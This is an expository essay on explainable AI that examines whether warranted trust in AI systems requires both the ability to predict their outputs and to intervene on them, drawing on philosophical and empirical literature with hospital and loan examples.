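# Whether trust in AI requires both prediction and intervention, and what follows for explainable AI

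## What do trust, prediction and intervention mean when said of an AI system?

Explainable AI (XAI) research develops methods to help people understand why an AI system produces its outputs. AI systems now help lenders decide who gets a loan and help doctors read scans, and often nobody, including the developers, can say why a system produced a particular output. Many people conclude that AI must be explainable before anyone can trust it. One precise version of this claim is that trust requires the ability both to predict what a system will do and to intervene when it should do something else. On this view, an explanation supports trust only if it helps people do both.

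To judge that view, we first need to define its terms, because researchers use them in conflicting ways. Psychologists may measure "trust" by counting how often people follow a machine's advice or by giving them a questionnaire. "Predictive accuracy" can refer to how well a system predicts the world or how well people predict the system. "Intervention" can refer to a loan applicant paying off a credit card or a hospital switching a system off.

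### Opaque systems and explanations

A system is opaque when people can inspect its operations but cannot say why it gave an output, because the operations are too numerous or too hard to interpret. Opacity is different from secrecy. A bank could end the secrecy of its scoring formula by publishing it, but publishing a deep neural network would not make the network less opaque. Such a network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on examples sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, so no programmer chose them for reasons she could explain.

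Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, point out that no person or group can stop a deep neural network at a given moment and account for its whole state, and that the states one step before and after are hardly easier to recover. They call this epistemic opacity, and distinguish it from methodological opacity, which comes from complex or proprietary coding practices, and semantic opacity, the difficulty of saying what a system's internal quantities represent in the world. They also report Creel's distinction between three kinds of transparency: knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, knowing how the code implements it, and knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion. These can occur separately, so an engineer can know every line of the code without knowing why the program flagged a particular scan.

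XAI methods try to supply some of the missing understanding, usually without explaining the entire system. Durán and Pozzi retell a case from Datta, Sen and Zick in which a classifier put a 23-year-old man from Vietnam into the low-income group although he had $14,000 in capital gains. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 fall into that group, so one might suspect that his origin had counted against him. An XAI method measured how much each item in his profile influenced the output, and found that marital status, relationship and education had more influence than ethnicity and country of origin. Such an explanation, with a number for each input feature, is called a feature attribution. A counterfactual explanation instead gives a different input that would have changed the output, for example that a rejected loan applicant would have got the loan with 5,000 more in yearly income.

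### Reliance, trust and warranted trust

Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one believes about the system. It is behaviour, so researchers can observe it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) gives "weight of advice" as one measure. A person makes an estimate, sees the system's estimate and then makes a final one. The weight of advice is the change in her estimate divided by the difference between the system's estimate and her first one. If she first estimates a rent at 1,000, the system estimates 1,400 and she settles on 1,300, the weight is 300/400, or 0.75.

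Trust is an attitude, distinct from reliance. A clerk whose employer requires her to follow the software relies on it but may not trust it. Other people say they trust a system and then check every figure. Scharowski and colleagues complain that XAI research has often conflated the two. One experiment they cite defined trust as the share of machine predictions that people followed, another used a survey scale, and both reported their results as findings about trust. Appropriate reliance is a third concept, which means following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats its measurement as a separate matter. Someone who accepts every output of a system that is right 95 times in 100 relies on it appropriately in 95 cases and inappropriately in the other five.

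Trusting a system, in the thin sense, means accepting a risk while expecting the system to do what one relies on it to do. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) bases a definition of this kind on a simple account of trust between people, in which one person trusts another if she expects the other to serve her interests and lets herself be exposed to what the other does. Applied to AI, the definition requires a risk, meaning an event that the person does not want and regards as possible but not certain. A loan officer who uses a credit score takes a risk, because a wrong score may lead to a default. Trust is not at issue when someone queries the model for fun and already knows the answer, because that person risks nothing. On this account, people trust in order to anticipate how the system will behave.

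What they anticipate depends on a "contract", a notion that Jacovi and colleagues take from the philosophers Hawley and Tallant. A contract is a commitment about what the system will do: classify samples correctly, say, or treat applicants of different races alike. Jacovi and colleagues insist that any discussion of trust make the contract explicit, since the same person can trust a system under one contract and distrust it under another. They quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman on his word processor, which he was sure would handle simple documents and equally sure would crash on long ones. A single score for his trust in the program would have hidden both facts. (*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) gives the name "trustworthiness profile" to the full collection of contracts that a system has to keep.)

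A model M is trustworthy with respect to a contract C if M can keep C. A person H trusts M with respect to C if H perceives M as trustworthy in that respect and accepts vulnerability to M's actions. H can be wrong about M's trustworthiness. H's trust is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it, which we can test by asking whether a change in M's ability to keep C would change H's trust.

Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool because its screens look expensive. Her trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if someone ruined the underlying model. This is true even if the tool happens to be excellent. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. But people need some way to notice that the model has changed, and a short trial may not give them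 one. Jacovi and colleagues call the methods in this area underdeveloped.

Warranted trust in an AI system can come from its visible reasoning, which Jacovi and colleagues call "intrinsic" trust, or from its observed behaviour, which they call "extrinsic" trust. Similarly, a patient may believe a doctor because the doctor cites respectable studies or has a long history of correct diagnoses. Intrinsic trust requires a person to understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning has to match what she already considers good reasoning on the subject. A layman can follow every branch of a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions, and still not know whether a specialist would ask those questions. Extrinsic trust can come from test results, records of the system in use or an expert's word. It is warranted only to the extent that the cases in the evaluation resemble future cases.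 A difference between the two is called distribution shift.

Trust between people usually involves more than any of this. Durán and Pozzi describe it as reliance plus an "extra factor", which various philosophers identify with goodwill, responsibility or commitment. A patient expects her physician to prescribe the right medicine and to have her interests at heart. If he turns out not to care about her interests, she feels betrayed and may fairly demand an apology, which nobody would demand from a light bulb that failed. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) quotes Annette Baier, who distinguished relying on a person's good will from relying on their dependable habits. The article also reports another distinction, in which relying on someone means predicting what they will do and trusting them means judging that they ought to do it.

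Writers in this tradition use "reliance" for one's whole relation to a stool or a car, which is wider than the behavioural sense. Jacovi and colleagues hold that AI systems have no real intent, but they prefer to speak of trust in AI because people attribute intentions to the systems. Writers disagree about whether the richer kind of trust suits AI at all.

### Task accuracy and predictability

For a case x with true answer y, an AI system gives the output f(x). Before seeing the output, a person expects it to be g(x). Task accuracy is the share of cases in which f(x) = y, and predictability is the share in which g(x) = f(x), so either can be high while the other is low.

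People can predict a system's output perfectly even when the system does its task badly. For example, if a medical test always returns "no", anybody can predict its output after a few trials, but it never detects a sick patient. Its task accuracy is 50% in a group where half the people are ill. In a screening programme where 20 people in 1,000 are ill, its task accuracy is 98%, but the test is still useless, so high task accuracy can also be misleading.

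A model that reads 1,000 scans and gets 950 right is 95% accurate, whichever 50 it gets wrong. If all 50 errors are on images from one old scanner, the staff can learn to double-check that scanner's images. But if the errors are on scans that look easy to everyone, the staff won't know which scans to double-check. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes the same point with six imaginary systems that all succeed 62.5% of the time, under conditions that vary in "windingness" and "fogginess". Some succeed and fail in a pattern that an observer could easily anticipate, and others do not.

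Current AI systems are known to make errors in unexpected places. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a "jagged frontier", where systems fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks that people find hard. People's guesses about where a model will do well therefore matter as much as its average performance. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) found that, when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse than less capable ones on the cases people choose to give them.

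Predicting a model's output is different from predicting whether that output will be correct. A radiologist who consults a model because she cannot tell what a scan shows is in no position to predict its output, but she may still be able to predict whether it will be correct. Jacovi and colleagues think this second kind of prediction is what "trusting a model to be correct" means. Their example is a model that sorts cases into two classes and is no more accurate overall than a coin flip, but errs in a pattern. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on one half of the population and 10% of the time on the other half, which averages to 50%. An explanation that reveals the pattern does not change the model's average accuracy, but it lets a user follow the model for the first half and ignore it for the second.

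A system's own confidence might give the same kind of warning. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools), asking them to rate their confidence after each task. They scored the ratings on calibration and discrimination. Good calibration means that tasks rated at 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time, and good discrimination means that successes get higher ratings than failures. An agent that rates every one of 100 tasks at 90% and completes 90 of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which ten will fail. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on simulated customer service but not on a set of general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. The study measured how informative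 the agents' ratings are, but not how well people forecast an agent's behaviour with or without them.

### Intervention: where, by whom, and with what knowledge

An intervention is a deliberate change to an input, an output, the model or its use, made to alter what happens. Its role in trust is less obvious than that of prediction. *Transparency and Trust in Human-AI-Interaction* (2020) adopts a definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The claim that trust needs intervention as well as prediction therefore requires an argument and cannot be established by definition.

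People can intervene at four points, and different people usually hold them.

| What changes | Who usually holds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The case put in | The affected person | A loan applicant pays off a debt and applies again |
| The output | The operator | A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient |
| The model | The developer | A designer notices that performance is drifting and retrains the system |
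| The use of the system | The deploying organisation | A hospital suspends the tool for some conditions |

The last three examples follow *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which is about the people assigned to oversee a system. The loan applicant is not one of those people, but she too can act on what the system does. Interventions at the four points also differ in how many cases they affect. When a radiologist overrides an output, she changes one patient's report, and the model will make the same mistake on the next similar scan. Retraining affects every later case, including those the model would have got right without it. Stopping can be partial, as when a governance committee restricts a tool to certain groups of patients. Gaube and colleagues treat the positions as roles, so one person can hold more than one. A radiologist may correct a report herself and also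 pass the pattern of errors on to people who can have the model changed, and a compliance officer may order a retraining that she could not carry out.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, distinguish being able to intervene ("causal power") from knowing what an intervention would do ("epistemic access"). They also list self-control and fitting intentions as conditions for effective oversight.

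Power to intervene means having the access, authority and time to make the change. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while a committee that receives a system's recommendations on university applicants may need only the right to disregard them. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only appear to give a person power, as when a stop button doesn't work or a workplace ignores the operator's decisions by default.

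Knowledge of effects means knowing what a given intervention would change. It is one part of epistemic access, which also includes knowing what state the system is in and what risks are imminent. Sterz and colleagues say the knowledge need not be perfect, only sufficient for the purpose. A rejected loan applicant who learns that a higher income would have got her the loan has knowledge of effects, but she cannot use it if she cannot earn more. An operator, by contrast, may have full authority to shut a system down without knowing how the shutdown would affect the processes that depend on it.

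What a person needs to know also depends on the point at which she acts. An applicant needs to know how the output would change if her details changed. An operator who overrides a diagnosis mainly needs to know about effects outside the model, such as what happens to a patient who gets the other treatment. A developer needs to know how retraining will affect cases nobody has complained about. A hospital that suspends the tool needs to know how well its staff read scans without it.

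## Why would trust need both prediction and intervention?

People rely on an AI system for cases that nobody has seen yet, under conditions that may differ from those of any trial, and they know that the system will sometimes be wrong. Someone who starts from these facts can argue as follows:

1. Trust is warranted only if it is a well-founded expectation about what the system will do, held by someone who stands to lose if the expectation fails.
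2. Conditions change between the cases that taught a person what to expect and the cases in which she relies on the system, so her expectation has to hold for new cases.
3. A pattern that merely accompanies the system's behaviour can fail as soon as somebody changes something, so she has to know what makes the difference to the output.
4. The system will still make errors, so someone has to be able to act on them.
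5. Warranted trust therefore needs both prediction and intervention, and an explanation earns trust by supplying both.

This argument is reconstructed from parts supplied by different authors, none of whom derives the conclusion in this way. Weld and Bansal (2018) come closest to stating it in full, in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*. They hold that people must make AI systems intelligible in order to trust their behaviour. For this, users should be able to see which factors caused an action, so that they can predict how a change in the situation would have altered it, and they should also have effective control. Weld and Bansal define a model as intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to one feature will change the output and can reliably modify that response.

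Weld and Bansal prefer this definition to an older one, under which a person understands a model if she can predict its output for a given input. Anyone who can predict the output for every input can also predict the effect of a change, by comparing the outputs before and after it. But a person can sometimes predict the effect of a change without being able to predict the output. For example, a program that judges whether a film review is positive may add up weights for thousands of words. Nobody can do that sum in her head, but anyone who looks up the weight for "dreadful" can tell which way the score will move if the reviewer deletes the word.

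They do not say why trust in particular should require control. They want intelligibility mostly for practical reasons. It helps people notice that a model has the wrong objective or lacks an important feature, and give better instructions to a news feed or a household robot. The numbered argument needs more than these practical reasons, because it has to derive the need for both prediction and intervention from the nature of trust.

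### Expectations that have to survive a change

The first premise follows Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust. Under their definition, the user has to anticipate the impact of a model's decisions, not just its output. A doctor who could predict every flag a model puts on a scan would still need to know what the hospital does with the flagged patients.

The second premise rests on distribution shift. In *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, Watson (2022) notes that a good track record does not guarantee future success. Some defenders of opaque systems answer that sufficiently good testing can deal with this. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) reviews four papers that argue against requiring explanations and concludes that they do not rule out the requirement.

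The best-known case concerns pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients would die of it. As Weld and Bansal describe the model, it adds up a contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A doctor can view each contribution as a graph. The graph for asthma showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, although doctors expect it to raise the risk. The records were correct. Asthma patients with pneumonia had died less often because doctors knew the danger and treated them early and aggressively.

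The model did well on test cases. Watson asks what would happen in a new hospital whose doctors do not already give asthma patients extra care, perhaps because they let a model decide who needs treatment first. The model would rate these patients as low-risk, and the staff would let them wait. Their low death rate, which depended on prompt treatment, would then disappear. In this case, using the model is enough to change the conditions under which it was accurate, without any outside shock.

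So the second premise seems sound, at least for systems that influence the cases they will later judge. Weld and Bansal add spam detection and online advertising, where the cases keep changing because opponents adapt. The premise is weaker for a system that does one narrow job in a stable setting. A person who trusts such a system may never need to expect anything about how it behaves outside the conditions in which it was tested.

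### The barometer and what makes the difference

The third premise draws on interventionism, the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causal explanation. On this theory, an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different, which a list of things that usually occur together does not.

A barometer shows why. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings storms, so the needle is a good guide to the weather. But pushing the needle back up won't prevent the storm, and it makes the needle useless for forecasting, because its position no longer depends on the air pressure. Statisticians write the probability of a storm given that the needle is low as P(storm | needle low), and the probability of a storm if somebody sets the needle low as P(storm | do(needle low)). The first probability is high, while the second is the ordinary rate of storms at that time of year.

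Watson sets out Woodward's conditions for explaining why an outcome Y had the value y when X had the value x:

- The generalisations in the explanation are at least approximately accurate, and so are the observations that X was x and Y was y.
- According to the explanation, setting X to x yields y.
- There is some other value x′ such that setting X to x′ would yield a different outcome y′, and the explanation gives that outcome correctly.

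The needle fails the last condition because moving it doesn't change the weather. Air pressure meets the condition, even though nobody can raise the air pressure over a coastline, because Woodward's theory concerns what would happen under a change, whether or not anyone can make that change. An intervention in his sense is a change that sets X independently of X's usual causes, so that any effect on Y must come from X. It doesn't require a person or a purpose, whereas a radiologist can intervene in an AI system only if she has access and enough time.

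Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, quotes Woodward's description of causal relationships as "potentially exploitable for purposes of manipulation and control". Yao also notes that Woodward prefers causal relationships that still hold when the background changes a great deal to those that hold only in special circumstances. The argument about trust depends on this condition too, because knowing what makes the difference in current cases helps a person with new cases only if the same thing still makes the difference in them.

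A pattern that predicts an AI system's output can fail when someone deliberately changes the input. Weld and Bansal reproduce an example from Goodfellow and colleagues, in which an imperceptibly small change to a picture of a panda led an image recogniser to label it a gibbon. On ordinary photographs, a person could predict the label well by looking at the animal, because what people see in natural pictures usually goes together with whatever the recogniser responds to. The change to the panda picture affected what the recogniser responds to but not what people see.

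### A model that responds to a tag

A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. A hospital's AI model flags a scan if and only if the image carries a portable scanner's tag, but nobody on the staff knows this. Portable scanners are used for patients who are too ill to move, most of whom are in ward A. The tag appears on 475 of 500 scans from ward A and 25 of 500 from ward B.

A nurse who watches the results concludes that the model flags scans from ward A. She correctly predicts the model's output for the 475 tagged scans in ward A and the 475 untagged scans in ward B, or 950 out of 1,000. She scores 95% on the usual measure of predictability, and most people would say she knows what to expect from the model.

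The hospital then buys more portable scanners, and the staff toss a coin to decide which kind to use on each patient. The model stays the same, but about half the scans in each ward now carry the tag. The nurse's rule is right for about 250 scans in ward A and 250 in ward B, which is no better than guessing. A colleague who expects the model to flag tagged scans is right about all 1,000, before and after the change.

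The coin toss serves the same purpose as random assignment in a drug trial. In Watson's example, all the men in a group take a drug and none of the women do, so nobody can tell whether the drug or the patients' sex accounts for their health. Assigning the drug at random breaks the link between sex and treatment. In the hospital, the severity of a patient's illness used to determine both her ward and her scanner, and the coin toss broke the link between ward and scanner.

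The colleague could have found her rule without a coin toss, because it fits all 50 exceptions to the nurse's rule. But she could not have learned just by watching whether the model responds to the tag or to something that always comes with the tag, such as a grainier image. To find out, she could erase the tag from some of the flagged scans and run the model on them again. If it no longer flags them, it was responding to the tag.

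For this test she must be able to run the model as often as she likes, but she does not need to look inside it. The third premise is therefore weaker than it may seem. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that the ability to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. He could accept the premise without giving up his view, but he would reject the further claim that a model cannot be trusted until there is an explanation of how it works.

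The colleague's discovery should not make her trust the model more, either. Its flags may have been right fairly often, because patients who are too ill to move are more likely to have something wrong on their scans. But the staff could learn nothing from a flag that they could not have read off the tag, and since the coin toss they can learn almost nothing from it. Because she can predict the model perfectly and knows how to change its output, she should stop relying on it for diagnosis. A good explanation of a bad system should lower people's trust in it. If prediction and intervention matter to warranted trust, they can only be necessary for it, not sufficient.

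### What counts as explaining an output

Watson applies Woodward's conditions to AI. In his example, a highly accurate model diagnoses a man called Jack with a rare disease. Jack has no outward symptoms, the treatment is dangerous, and his doctor is as puzzled as he is. When they ask why the model made the diagnosis, the software company tells them to accept it because the model is very accurate.

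Watson thinks they want a causal account of the output and could get one by experiment. They could look for a medically similar patient who received a different diagnosis, or feed the model invented cases that match Jack's in all but one respect. If the model does not diagnose the disease in a patient just like Jack but with a lower heart rate, they may conclude that his heart rate was causally responsible for the diagnosis. In Watson's view, all the main explanation methods are likewise meant to explain why the model gave one output rather than another for a certain input, and an explanation succeeds only if it meets Woodward's three conditions.

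Jack's doctor has learned something about the model but possibly nothing about the disease. If she gave Jack a drug that slowed his heart, the model might no longer predict the disease even though his health had not changed. Watson complains that writers on explanation methods often demand faithful explanations without saying whether these should be faithful to the model or to the real-world process that produced the data.

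Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, distinguishes knowing what caused a model's output from knowing how the features influence one another in the world, such as how income and postcode are connected, and from knowing what a particular person can control. A rejected loan applicant may need to know what counted against her, whether moving house would affect her income, and whether she can move.

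Other writers use "intervention" to mean acting on the world, not on the model. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, contrast "prediction accuracy" with "intervention accuracy" to ask whether a model can help people influence outcomes, such as a patient's recovery. They argue that causal relationships hold across different environments, so models that capture them cope better with distribution shift. This is a reason to build models on causal knowledge of diseases and treatments, but it does not show that a doctor must know what drives a model's outputs before she can trust them. The third premise therefore needs separate support.

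To meet that premise, Woodward requires an explanation to include a generalisation that connects causes with effects. According to Baron, Buijsman (2022) based his account of XAI on this requirement and argued that explanations of Woodward's kind should replace those that offer only counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) similarly argues that each counterfactual needs a causal equation to support it. In the hospital case, a patient who learns that the model would not have flagged her scan without the tag learns only about that scan, whereas the rule that the model flags every tagged scan also applies to later scans.

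The second premise favours Buijsman here because it requires expectations about new cases. Baron himself is less critical of counterfactual explanations. He thinks they give people some causal information but do not reliably give them all of it, and he would combine them with Woodward's approach. He now leads a University of Melbourne project, *An Interventionist Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which aims to develop explanation methods from interventionism.

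One explanation is also unlikely to serve every kind of intervention. Yao sorts explanations by the change someone wants to make. A person who asks why a model classifies images as it does may want to know which features of a picture matter, which would help her change the output for similar pictures. Or she may want to know how the labels were distributed in the training data, which would help her change the model's behaviour by training it on different data. The second explanation would not help someone who can only alter the picture.

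### Understanding as a set of abilities

The argument so far treats prediction and intervention as abilities a person has. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose that researchers treat understanding as abilities too. They group these abilities into six clusters and illustrate them with a system that ranks job applicants, including a woman called April.

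| Ability | What a person can do | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Grasp what an output stands for | The manager sees that a number gives April's rank |
| Assessing | Judge when an output or some other aspect of the system is inadequate | April judges whether her rejection was fair |
| Predicting | Anticipate what the system will do | A consultant expects a high rank for April and urges her to apply |
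| Intervening | Act on the system to reach a goal | April adds information that she knows to be influential |
| Explaining | Give causes, or describe how the parts work together | Someone points to the features that decided April's rank |
| Designing | Specify the parts of a system and their organisation so that it meets its requirements | A developer builds a system from features that support fair decisions |

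Speith and colleagues arrange the clusters in a pyramid, with abilities that tend to be more demanding higher up, and they place intervening above predicting. A person predicts by reasoning forwards from the conditions to what the system will do, and intervenes by reasoning backwards from the outcome she wants to the changes that would produce it. She may learn to predict just by watching inputs and outputs, as the nurse did, but to intervene she usually has to know which variables to change.

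Researchers can also test the two abilities separately. Speith and colleagues cite a study by Piltaver and colleagues, who asked people to derive a decision tree's output from an input and to find which values to change to get a different output. People can succeed on such tests by luck or by a shortcut, so Speith and colleagues suggest asking for predictions on a range of counterfactual cases. The nurse would pass an ordinary prediction test with 95% but fail one that included equal numbers of tagged scans from ward B and untagged scans from ward A.

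This account supports the claim that prediction and intervention are different abilities, and that an explanation may provide the first without the second. It gives less support to the claim that trust always needs both. Speith and colleagues think the ability someone needs depends on her purpose. An auditor checking the hiring system for fairness has to assess its statistics and predict whether it will stay fair. If it turns out to be unfair, a developer has to intervene, but the auditor does not.

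Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, also requires less than both prediction and intervention. He argues that people can often tell whether an automated decision is justified if the explanation has roughly the form of the reasons people give for their actions and lets them track the system's behaviour. Tracking is close to prediction, but he does not require control as well.

Speith and colleagues also discuss an objection from the philosopher Maya Krishnan that bears on the whole argument. She holds that abilities more plausibly result from interpretability than constitute it. A person may understand something and still be unable to act on it, since acting requires physical capacities unrelated to understanding. Speith and colleagues reply that they want a useful way to specify understanding, and that in practice people need those capacities too. That may be a fair defence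 of their proposal, but in making it they concede that the ability to intervene depends on both what a person knows and what she is in a position to do.

### Knowing the effects and having the power

In the hospital, one person may know the model's effects while another has the power to intervene. A doctor has worked out that the model flags tagged scans, but she has no authority to cancel the biopsies that hospital rules require for flagged patients. The technician who could switch the model off doesn't know about the tag.

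The claim that trust needs the "ability to intervene" is therefore two claims that rest on different premises. One is that trust needs knowledge of effects, which rests on the third premise, that patterns break when somebody changes something. A person needs this knowledge even if she never intends to touch the system, because other people will change things, as the hospital did when it bought new scanners. This is a stronger form of the prediction requirement, since she must be able to predict the system's behaviour under changes as well as under present conditions. Anyone who accepts that trust needs predictions that hold for new cases already has a reason to accept this stronger requirement.

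The argument that trust requires the power to intervene depends on the fourth premise, that errors will remain. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) calls on researchers to "enable people to intervene when AI systems inevitably make mistakes". It notes that this is already easy when little is at stake, such as when someone corrects an email program that has missorted a message. It sets 2040 as a target for high-risk uses in which people trust a system to convey its uncertainty and let them step in.

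Time may be the main limit on people's power to intervene. Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works* describes a US Department of Defense requirement that a human either start each action an AI system recommends or be able to interrupt actions the system starts. The article argues that this requirement is unlikely to last, because AI systems nested inside other systems will make decisions too fast for people to intervene.

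It is less clear that the fourth premise has anything to do with warranted trust. Suppose a hospital has excellent grounds for expecting a tool to be wrong once in 1,000 cases. That expectation is equally well founded whether or not someone can correct the error in time. Shen mentions aircraft collision systems, which people trust even though they work without human intervention. The premise does support a claim about risk. Errors do less harm when someone can catch them, so it is more reasonable to accept being exposed to them. To conclude that trust requires intervention, one has to add that certain risks are unacceptable unless someone can limit the damage. That is plausible for biopsies but much less so for film recommendations.

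The premise also leaves open who must be able to intervene. The person who trusts the tool needs her own well-founded expectation of what it will do, but a patient may be content to leave intervention to the hospital, as long as she has reason to think it would suspend the tool if necessary.

An explanation can help people predict a system and understand what a change would do, but it cannot give the night doctor permission to cancel a biopsy. If trust does require the power to intervene, hospitals and regulators have to supply that power, and it would be wrong to call an explanation method a failure for not doing so. At most, an explanation can provide this knowledge and be useful to people who already have the power to intervene.

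The reverse case is a control whose effects nobody can predict. Suppose a different model flags 100 of 1,000 scans, and 40 of the flagged patients are ill. The staff complain of too many alarms, so the technician turns down a setting marked "sensitivity" until only 50 flags remain. If the 50 lost flags were all false alarms, the model still catches the 40 ill patients, but if they included the flags for all 40, it now catches none. The technician sees 50 flags on his screen either way. *You should not control what you do not understand (2020)* warns that giving users control over a model may do harm if they do not properly understand how it works, and says developers should improve that understanding before they hand over more control.

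An intervention on the pneumonia model can be much better informed. Weld and Bansal point out that an expert can set the asthma term to zero. Suppose that the term had lowered a patient's log odds of dying by 0.5 and that no paired term involves asthma. Deleting it multiplies the patient's predicted odds of dying by about 1.65, whatever her other features are, and a doctor can calculate this before making the change. The edited model is still wrong, since it now treats asthma as harmless. Weld and Bansal's other remedy is to add a feature that records whether the patient has recently seen a lung specialist and retrain the model. This might correct the error at its source, but the doctor can no longer calculate the result in advance. Weld and Bansal say only that the new model would "likely" show asthma raising the risk.

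## Is a good record of accuracy enough for trust?

Shen uses pacemakers to show that people can come to trust a device without understanding it. A heart patient with a new pacemaker checks her own pulse at first and gradually stops, though she probably couldn't explain how the device works or correct it if it failed. Shen adds that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines in the same way. If this trust is warranted, trust does not in general require explanation or intervention, and anyone who demands them for AI has to say how AI differs from a pacemaker.

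### Reliability instead of transparency

Some philosophers think a good record of accuracy is enough for trust. Their case draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot describe the process. For example, a child who sees a cup on a table is justified in believing that it is there, although she knows nothing about retinas.

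In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma extended this theory to medical AI under the name computational reliabilism. One of their examples is a system that recommends chemotherapy doses. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026), Buijsman quotes their view that doctors may trust the dose because the system is reliable.

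For computational reliabilists, a high test score is not enough to make a system reliable. Durán also asks how people specified, coded, used and maintained it, and looks for "reliability indicators" such as formal methods, performance metrics, expert competence and the research culture behind the system. Buijsman gives the example of a system that computes a criminality score from photographs of faces. It might do well on a technical test, but computational reliabilists would reject it because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

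This stricter standard makes the theory more plausible but less of an alternative to understanding. Experts can reject the face system because they know what it uses. In the earlier hospital example, an expert would have rejected the portable scanner's tag as a sign of disease, but somebody first had to discover that the model responded to it.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation methods cannot solve the problem of opacity. Suppose a method P produces a heatmap that is meant to show how an opaque system A reached its output. A user who sees the heatmap still needs a reason to believe it represents A correctly. If she needs another method to check P, she will need another to check that one, and so on without end.

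In his earlier paper, Buijsman answers that the regress does not have to start. Many explanation methods are not themselves opaque, and some correctly describe at least part of a system's behaviour. To test a counterfactual explanation that an applicant would have got the loan with 5,000 more in income, anyone with access to the system can change the income and run it again. Buijsman concedes that no existing method makes an opaque system transparent. Durán and Jongsma are right that a persuasive picture is no evidence of how a system works, but they have not shown that such evidence is impossible to get.

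### What medicine does without

Alex John London reached a similar conclusion from the history of medicine in a 2019 article. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. They have also harmed patients by relying on treatments that made sense in theory but didn't work. London concludes that people should not put explainability ahead of accuracy where they understand the underlying causes poorly. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests.

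In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) make the same point about paracetamol and add that most people trust the drug because of clinical trials and the agencies that approve drugs, and would stop trusting an approved drug if they thought the agency had no interest in patients' safety. On this view, a system that is reliable and ethically justifiable deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

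London may overstate the conflict between accuracy and explainability. The 2026 Buijsman paper cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between them. Buijsman's earlier objection is that a treatment differs from a decision. A doctor who cannot say how lithium works can still say why she prescribes it, for example because it has helped patients with similar symptoms. But London could reply that a doctor who follows a well-tested AI system can give the same kind of reason, since the system has been right about similar patients.

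A bigger difficulty for London is that drugs are supported by a different kind of evidence. A randomised trial shows the effects of prescribing a drug, even if it reveals nothing about the mechanism. A system's accuracy on old scans shows only how often its outputs matched the diagnoses. The pneumonia model did well by that measure and could still have harmed asthma patients. To get equally good evidence about an AI system, a hospital would have to compare patients treated with and without it, preferably after assigning them at random. London's argument therefore supports doing without knowledge of mechanisms, but not relying on a record of accuracy alone.

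Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) takes on three reasons for demanding explanations. Buijsman summarises them in his later paper:

- **Justification.** People may want an explanation before they believe an output. Krishnan gives the reliabilist answer, that a sufficiently reliable process already justifies the belief.
- **Discrimination.** People may want an explanation to find out whether a system treats groups unfairly. Krishnan answers that they can compare its outputs across groups and correct the bias without understanding the model.
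- **Reconciliation.** A doctor who disagrees with a system has to decide what to make of its output. Krishnan suggests that it is enough to know which features the system considered.

Her answer on discrimination works for the groups that people think to compare. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent system that allocates donor organs fairly, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. They use the example to show that understanding is not sufficient for trust, because anyone who learned about the rule would trust the system less. The example also shows that outcome statistics can miss this kind of unfairness, since nobody would compare patients by the colour of their cars without already suspecting something, whereas a person who could read the rule would find the problem at once.

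Buijsman replies to Krishnan's suggestion about reconciliation that, in experiments, showing people which features mattered most has done little to improve their decisions. This is evidence against the suggestion, but it does not show that a better explanation would help.

### Whether the right kind of trust needs explanations

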